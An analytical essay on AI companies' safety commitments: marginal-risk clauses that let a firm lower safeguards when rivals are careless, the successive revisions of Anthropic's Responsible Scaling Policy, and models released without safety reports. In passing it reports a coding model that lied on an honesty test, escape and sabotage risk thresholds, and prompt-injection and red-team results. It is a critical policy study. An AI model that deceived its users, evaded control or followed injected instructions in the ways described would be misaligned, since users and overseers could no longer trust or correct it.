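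A company assessing a rival's model often has to rely on what the rival publishes, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. A common measure would help, but none is ready. OpenAI has proposed basing one on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

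Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret for good reason, since a published filter is easier to evade. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal everything its developer has done. Williams and colleagues argue that companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge a competitor's reliably. Joint testing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's evaluations of each other's models, could make this easier.

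A company may wrongly lower its safeguards if it overrates the danger of a rival's model or underrates the rival's protections, and commercial pressure gives it a motive to err that way. The opposite errors don't offset this, because they only leave its safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's clause, one rival with an equally dangerous model and weaker safeguards is enough to allow lower safeguards, so the risk of a mistake grows with the number of rivals. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival meets this description. If it examines eight rivals and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

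### When lower safeguards would leave total risk unchanged

Even if a company had perfect information about its rival, it could lower its safeguards without increasing the risk to the public only under certain conditions, which differ by type of harm.

Misuse is the most favourable case for the argument that if a terrorist can already get help from Cedar's model, Alder's refusal to give the same help saves nobody. This is true only if the terrorist knows that Cedar's model will help and can easily switch to it. He may not know, since information about dangerous capabilities isn't always public, and he may simply try the best-known model. Williams and colleagues call both conditions questionable. They think switching is usually easy but can be hard when the alternative is an open model that users have to run themselves.

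A further condition is that two poorly protected models are no more useful to an attacker than one, which the brief describes as unlikely. Different models have different strengths, and the brief cites research by Jones and colleagues (2024) on how attackers can combine models to do what no single one would. If Cedar's model is good at planning an attack and Alder's is good at writing the code, Alder's safeguards still matter after Cedar releases its model.

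The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues mention accidents such as bad medical advice, help with suicide and damage to users' mental health. Suppose Cedar has 1 million users and Alder has 20 million. Alder's safeguards still protect its own users after Cedar's release, so if Alder drops to Cedar's level of protection, the number of people using a poorly protected model rises from 1 million to 21 million. Total risk would stay the same only if Alder's change exposed nobody new, which is hardly possible for a popular product.

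The argument is weakest for autonomy risks, in which a model escapes human control. Each poorly controlled model is a separate opportunity for escape. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two independent ones have a 1.99% chance (1 − 0.99²), almost double. Escaped models might also interact, for example by exchanging code. Google DeepMind's framework is consistent with this distinction in one respect. It lists rivals' capabilities and safeguards as a consideration in deciding whether a model is adequately protected against misuse, but not in the corresponding test for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

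### Krueger's case against marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a justification for any company's dangerous AI development. He compares AI developers with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If one laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic each month, learning that another laboratory is equally careless does not give its staff a better excuse. Krueger adds that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that a norm of judging each one by its marginal risk works against this.

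Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes treat one more laboratory working on a common virus as a small addition to the risk, which gives some support to the opposite view. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI developers mostly set their own limits.

Krueger also has practical objections. A company can easily satisfy a limit on the marginal risk of each release by releasing smaller improvements more often. In the earlier example, it could raise the risk by 63% in ten releases instead of one. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, but Krueger says he has not seen anyone propose one. The increases also add up across companies. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

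His remaining objection is that even a tenth of a serious risk of human extinction would be unacceptable. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so if the total risk is spread evenly among them, each developer's share is between a tenth and a third.

One commenter replied that a developer's marginal risk could be far smaller than its even share. In the commenter's example, each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and whichever it is has a 10% chance of having made its system safe. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

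0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

A third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, because a catastrophe was already likely. Krueger agreed that his even split was too simple and said he would edit his post. He acknowledges in a footnote to the post that the split overstates marginal risk when one disaster would kill everyone, or when all the developers share a flawed technology.

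The example corrects Krueger's arithmetic but strengthens his case against using marginal risk to decide what is acceptable. All three developers are alike, so each can say it adds 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Their marginal risks sum to 8.64 points, while the total risk is 89.28%. If a regulator allowed each developer to add up to 3 points, all three would pass and the world would still face a nearly 90% chance of catastrophe. The probabilities are invented and the commenter called the model oversimplified, but the same problem can arise whenever any one of several developers could cause the harm alone.

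Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine operator can truthfully argue that he would have fallen ill without its contribution, but some legal systems still hold every operator liable for failing to protect him. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face the same kind of liability, especially if they recognised a danger and then weakened their safeguards because a competitor's were weak, though the brief doesn't include a full legal analysis.

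### Where the companies' argument holds

Safeguards use resources and can set a company back against its competitors. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and later acknowledged that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If a company spends money on a safeguard that protects nobody, it has less left for effective ones.

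The case for lowering a safeguard is strongest when anyone can download a model that gives competent help with a certain kind of attack, and its developer can no longer recall it. Attackers must also know about the model and be able to run it easily, and a second model must add nothing to what they can do. Under these conditions, another company that blocks the same help from an equally capable model will prevent few attacks and may also turn away legitimate users such as security researchers. Protecting that company's model weights from theft would also do little against this kind of misuse, since thieves could download the other model. The European Union's code of practice appears to accept comparisons with open models for protecting weights from theft, but leaves the position on other safeguards unclear.

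Such a case applies to only one kind of misuse, and only while the models are equally capable. When the company builds a stronger model, its safeguards again block capabilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. A rival that sells access to its model instead of releasing the weights can also strengthen its safeguards later. OpenAI's clause doesn't require restoring a safeguard if that happens.

Making rivals more careful can also reduce the disadvantage that careful companies face. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards partly so that developers who take more precautions wouldn't fall behind. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cited its September pause as a decision it had made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In that instance OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of being more cautious, even though its written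 policy allows it to be less cautious when a rival is careless.

The companies' other defence is that absolute risk is very hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so researchers have little data for estimating their probability. Comparisons are easier, because testers can give one group of volunteers a new model and another group only older tools, and see how much further the first group gets with a task related to making a weapon. Williams and colleagues accept this argument and regard marginal risk as a sensible approach in general.

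But this argument supports making comparisons in general, and comparing a model with the tools of 2021 satisfies it as well as comparing it with a rival's latest model. Testers can withhold modern AI from the control group and reuse the same control conditions for the next model. They would still have to decide how much additional risk is acceptable, but a competitor's release wouldn't change the baseline.

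## How Anthropic changed its commitment to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) used a fixed baseline of this kind. It measured a model's danger against what people could do with search engines and textbooks, but without other companies' language models. It also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower ones, and each explicit promise to delay a model now depends on where its competitors stand.

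Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026:

| Version | Effective date | Main change to the pause or the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows lower safeguards if a rival's weak ones endanger the world |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds danger thresholds that call for security against theft by states |
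| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Reduces the range of insiders that security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Limits the promise to delay to certain competitive situations |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may also pause in other situations |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives an outside trust more say over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
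| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each higher level required stronger security before training and stronger protection against misuse before release.

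Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. To detect danger early enough to stop, it planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering one test would therefore be tested again at about 4/6, or 67%, of the dangerous level.

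If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

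Anthropic could relax these duties by moving a model to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It said it ruled out that last reason to avoid a "race to the bottom". Krueger likewise did not accept a rival's dangerous model as an excuse.

The exception for emergencies was narrow. Anthropic's example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help defend against it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met these conditions.

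Anthropic could still change the policy if its board approved, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The announcement was also a little softer than the policy. In it, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause when safety falls behind, while the policy explicitly committed the company to pausing.

### A wider clause in 2024

A footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave the company much more freedom to lower its safeguards. If another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading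 the US government to regulate.

A careless competitor could now be enough reason for Anthropic to relax its commitment to pause. Anthropic no longer had to face an imminent catastrophe or consult governments first. It also did not promise to stay more protective than the competitor, a promise OpenAI made when it adopted its own clause six months later. Anthropic did have to publish any revision of the policy before it took effect, so outsiders would have seen the change.

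The footnote affected only the safeguards. Anthropic still decided whether a model was dangerous enough to need them, at least for weapons, by comparing it with the online resources available in 2023. A rival's new model therefore couldn't make Anthropic's model count as less dangerous, whereas Meta's wording allowed a rival's model to have that effect.

Readers could easily have missed the footnote, which was attached to the rules for amending the policy. Anthropic left it out of the executive summary and the list of notable changes. In that list, Anthropic described the revision as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

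Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more options before a pause. If the company couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which standard it had missed. It would also pause training of any model that was at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

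Anthropic also lengthened the time between its regular tests from three months to six. In a review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The three-day delay was trivial, but Anthropic responded by doubling the interval, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed testing.

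### Security requirements in 2025

One threshold added in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model that could cause that much growth in one year would require at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, meaning protection against theft of its weights by states.

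In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the previous one, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. The footnote about competitors stayed the same.

Version 2.2, in May 2025, reduced the protection that the existing ASL-3 standard required. Until then, the standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic now excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as anyone with standing access to the systems that process model weights, or with the right to request temporary access. Anthropic still had to guard against employees without such access.

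Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft. That is plausible for misuse by amateurs. But the employees Anthropic excluded are the ones best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic also made the change in the month it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, when the standard was starting to matter. Anthropic didn't mention competitors in its stated reasons, so the change is also an example of a company weakening a fixed standard without any clause that depends on what competitors do.

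### How version 3 works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced most of this structure. Anthropic now lists four dangerous capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. For each, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

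Anthropic's plan is close to the recommendation for the less demanding of the two weapons thresholds. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters and access controls. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

The difference is much larger for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users or thieves backed by the most powerful states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require about SL4, the fourth of five security levels described by the research organisation RAND. It also recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing the model. Anthropic itself plans to research new forms of security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, examine its models'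 behaviour, improve its internal attacks on its safeguards, and publish the findings. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to protect models with a similar capability against theft by states, but version 3 makes this a recommendation to the industry, which binds Anthropic only in certain situations.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's public goals for improving its safeguards. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

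Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it estimates the risk that its public models and some internal ones pose after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The company must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if it thinks its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

The reports also make marginal risk a formal part of Anthropic's decisions. Its 2023 policy did not allow Anthropic to go ahead on the grounds that its own contribution to risk was small. Now, if Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly for that reason, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reason plays a major role in the decision, the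 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

### What triggers the promises to delay

The explicit promises to delay are in Appendix A, which describes three situations. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic is in the lead, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that poses this risk, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the risk is still not contained.

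If its competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. This duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or with one coming soon, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, so one competitor that can't is enough to remove it. If there are four such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

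The remaining promise covers individual safeguards and applies to less capable models too. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match that safeguard. It doesn't necessarily have to delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic has not promised to delay when it is level with or behind its rivals and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation a race is most likely to produce. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated that it may pause in any situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic says it was already free to pause under version 3.0, so the added wording clarifies its intentions without creating a duty.

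Much therefore depends on when a model counts as highly capable, and Anthropic has revised the definition repeatedly. Under version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

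Anthropic now measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The fastest rate in a period can't be lower than the average, so this part of the test is probably harder to meet than the original. Because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, it specified that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not meet this part of the test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. But AI could do much of the research at a company whose progress was steady, and the promises to delay would not apply until AI could replace the whole research staff.

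### From strong safeguards by default to weaker ones

GovAI, in its analysis of version 3, describes the change as a reversal of the default. The old policy began with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to reduce them if rivals lagged behind. The new one begins with less and adds more if rivals have strong safeguards or Anthropic has a clear lead. For a highly capable model, the two compare as follows:

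| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Required safeguards, or a pause | A strong argument that risk is contained, or a delay |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Required safeguards, or a pause | Match or exceed the rivals, or delay |
| A relevant rival has weak safeguards | Required safeguards, unless Anthropic decides to lower them | Anthropic's own plan, with no required delay |
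| Anthropic can't tell | Required safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic's own plan, with no required delay |

The last row may matter most in practice. Williams and colleagues found that companies often can't reliably assess a rival's models or safeguards. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't know whether one of its scenarios applies, and says it will use its best judgement. Under version 2, the strong requirements stayed in place when Anthropic lacked information about rivals. Under version 3, its promises to delay take effect only if it has clear or strong evidence, so when it lacks that information, it is free to continue.

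The two versions are most similar when a rival is careless, because version 2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in that case. But Anthropic would have had to make that decision openly and publish a revised policy. Version 3 contains no requirement that Anthropic would first need to lower, although it must still explain itself in a Risk Report.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. The total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while the rest continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

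The argument is sound if its estimates are right, but Anthropic is poorly placed to make them impartially. A pause makes the world less safe only if the company's research and influence at the frontier prevent more harm than its models cause. The argument also assumes that rivals would continue, when some of them, or a government, might respond to a leading company's pause. Version 2 already allowed for careless rivals, so the collective action problem alone doesn't explain why Anthropic reversed the default instead of keeping the exception.

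Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has publicly defended the new version, gives a reason that better explains the change. If crossing a threshold forces a company to pause or adopt very expensive safeguards, its staff have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed it. A strict promise can therefore make risk assessments less honest. Separating the assessment from the penalty should make it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous.

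Anthropic's experience just before the change suggests that the incentive could matter. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Such judgements leave more room for an incentive to influence the result.

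But a company can avoid some disputes about thresholds by applying the safeguard early, without giving up the promise to pause. Anthropic did this in the same episode. It had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. Version 3 also keeps part of the incentive that Karnofsky describes. Declaring a model highly capable can still oblige Anthropic to delay it, and can require an outside review of the Risk Report, so its staff have a reason to conclude that the model is not highly capable.

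### Objections and replies

Many readers had understood the promise to pause as unconditional, and some critics accused Anthropic of breaking it. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always included a procedure for changing it, that the first version had an exception for emergencies, and that the footnote about rivals had been public since October 2024.

The footnote is a weak defence, however, because Anthropic itself described the promise in broader terms. In version 3.0, it wrote that its previous policy had committed it to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. The critics had read the promise the same way, and Anthropic's description doesn't account for the footnote. Anthropic has a better defence against the charge that it broke its own rules, because it used the amendment procedure. But this doesn't address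 the concerns of people who relied on the promise, who may have joined or supported the company because they expected the pause to hold even when it put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

Some critics worry that Anthropic could also remove its other promises, such as those in Appendix A, which it can amend by the same procedure. They argue that a promise to pause is easy to make while models are far from dangerous, and that Anthropic loosened its promise as its models approached the thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic had described its ASL-3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

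One defence of the change is that openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and finding reasons why it doesn't apply. This is fair, since Anthropic published the new text with its reasons, and the Risk Reports give outsiders more to check. But this openness is mainly a reason to trust what Anthropic says about its current plans. A pause commitment is meant to let outsiders rely on what the company will do later, and the openness gives them little reason to do that.

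Other developers may treat the change as permission to loosen their own promises. Anthropic wanted its policy to be a model for the industry, and if other companies copy its stronger commitments, they may copy weaker ones too. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic says it will set an example with its safeguards and reports, and press for regulation that binds every developer. On this view, a promise that no company would keep in a race is also a poor model because it gives the public false confidence. But a firm promise can be useful even if it might fail under pressure, because employees, journalists and legislators can hold the company to a fixed standard, and the company has to explain itself when it wants to depart from that standard.

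### What weakened and what did not

GovAI found that version 3 expanded Anthropic's reporting and did not lower its existing safeguards, but weakened the pause commitment and the requirements for future security.

The commitment became weaker in the respects that matter most for models more dangerous than today's. Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with promises that apply only in particular competitive situations, and moved security against theft by states from its own requirements to its recommendations for the industry. But it added commitments to publish Risk Reports and, in some cases, to match better safeguards. Later revisions strengthened outside oversight. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

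Changes in practice are mostly about reporting, and some, such as the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, began before the new policy. In version 3.4 Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, but it also stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the full text. At least 200 employees must now see it, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

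The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place when version 3.0 took effect, so protection did not fall immediately. Whether the protection gap grows depends on what Anthropic does as its models become more capable. If its research projects achieve state-level security in time, the public will be as well protected as it would have been under the old requirement. If they don't, the new policy may allow Anthropic to continue, whereas the old one would have obliged it to stop unless it lowered the requirement.

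### Whether other developers followed Anthropic

The case that Anthropic's changes led other companies to loosen their commitments rests mainly on timing. Google DeepMind's broadest sentence on rivals' protocols and OpenAI's marginal risk clause both appeared within about six months of Anthropic's footnote. Five months after version 3.0, the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or withdrawn their pause promises.

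This sequence is consistent with imitation, and Anthropic had said in 2024 that it wanted its approach to be "exportable". But all these companies faced similar competition and could have reached similar conclusions separately. Version 3.0 can't have caused OpenAI's clause, which is ten months older. Google DeepMind also removed its broad sentence while Anthropic still had its footnote, so the companies weren't all moving in the same direction. Stronger evidence of imitation would be a rival citing Anthropic's decision as a reason for its own, or internal records showing that Anthropic's decision influenced a rival's.

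## Models released without the promised safety reports

AI developers' promise to publish a safety report for each major new model is the easiest of their promises for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether the report has appeared. In early 2025 OpenAI and Google each released an important system about three weeks before publishing its safety report, or system card, and OpenAI released another model without one. By 2026 the cards for the companies' main models were often long and detailed, but critics were still finding powerful versions that had no card.

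### What a system card lets outsiders check

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes the original model card as a modest proposal for a short document on a model's intended use and evaluation data. Frontier developers' system cards now also report the results of safety tests, which readers can compare with the limits in each developer's own framework.

In August 2025, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, according to Model Republic, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding, which critics could dispute only because they knew the score.

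A model card is the company's own account. *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (The AI Downside, 2026) points out that the company chooses what to include and faces no independent audit, so even a good card doesn't prove that the safeguards work. A company that publishes no card may still have run its tests.

When a safety report is late, outsiders can eventually check the results, but people have already been using the model without seeing them, and criticism comes too late to delay the release. When a report never appears, outsiders can't tell a model that passed its tests from one the company never tested. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argues that while companies regulate themselves, this kind of openness about testing is the only way to enforce good practice.

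### Which models the promise covered

At the White House in July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised to publish reports for all significant new models "within scope". They agreed to include their safety evaluations, each model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again at Seoul.

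The White House promise set no deadline, so a company could publish late without clearly breaking its wording. Like the Seoul commitments, it was relative in scope, covering only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model.

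The difference matters for any company behind the leader. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 80 on some scale of ability, and a company whose own best model scores 60 releases one that scores 75. Under the September wording the company has to publish a report, but under the July wording it doesn't.

### Three releases in early 2025

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption* reports that OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, on 2 February 2025. The tool ran on a version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Within days, *We're in Deep Research* criticised OpenAI for launching the tool without a system card, calling this strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments.

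OpenAI published the system card for its deep research tool 23 days after the tool's launch. That day, it also began offering the tool to subscribers paying $20 a month (Willison, *Deep research System Card*, 2025); previously, only a more expensive plan had included it. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company tested the tool before launch and used the time before the wider release for further tests. OpenAI seems to have treated the wider release, rather than the first one, as the point when the public needed a report.

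The first subscribers could have used the card's description of how malicious instructions on a web page could make the tool give wrong answers or leak a user's data. In one small test that included images, OpenAI's added protections cut the success rate of such attacks from 18.5% to 2.6%.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It called the model state of the art in its launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, and made it available immediately to developers and Gemini Advanced users. Google did not publish a model card at launch. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

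According to *Google Gemini’s frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* (2025), Google said the model had no model card because it was still experimental. That explanation did not apply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also lacked a card but which Google did not class as experimental. The last Google model with a card was Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long and said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until every user had the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google called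 any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

By 9 May, Google had added results for dangerous capabilities to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The company reported that the model had reached none of Google's critical danger levels but had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which is set well below the critical level as an early warning. Google said it was responding with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. People had been using the model for weeks before Google published these results.

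It is also unclear whether Google ran these tests before the release. In April, Google described its testing to Fortune as "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which the card treats as separate from tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the card, tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made Google confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose the outside testers and the dates of their work. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among its testers. The reply quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind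 of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) gives no date for the institute's tests.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, according to AllSides (2025), and decided not to publish a safety report for it. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes a spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It released those two models, with a safety report, two days after GPT-4.1.

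OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its popular GPT-4o, so many businesses were likely to switch. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, gave both models the same instructions for a financial adviser chatbot and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. This was partly because the instructions were written for the older model. SplxAI's testers got better results after spending four to five hours on new instructions, but a business without security specialists might never do that work. A safety report could have warned such customers before they switched.

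### Disputes in 2026

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google first told the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Model Republic, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests.

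A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update, which would mean people used an undocumented frontier model for seven days. The timing and the jump in performance make this plausible but don't prove it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a stronger version, GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March 2026. It published a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, an online forum post ("SOTA" means state of the art). The post argues that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, such as biological research. A correction adds that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. The missing card doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped safety evaluations,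 as the title states, because OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California law when it released the model in February 2026. The law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its *Preparedness Framework* requires at the model's level of cybersecurity risk. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards", but later acknowledges that the company's measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

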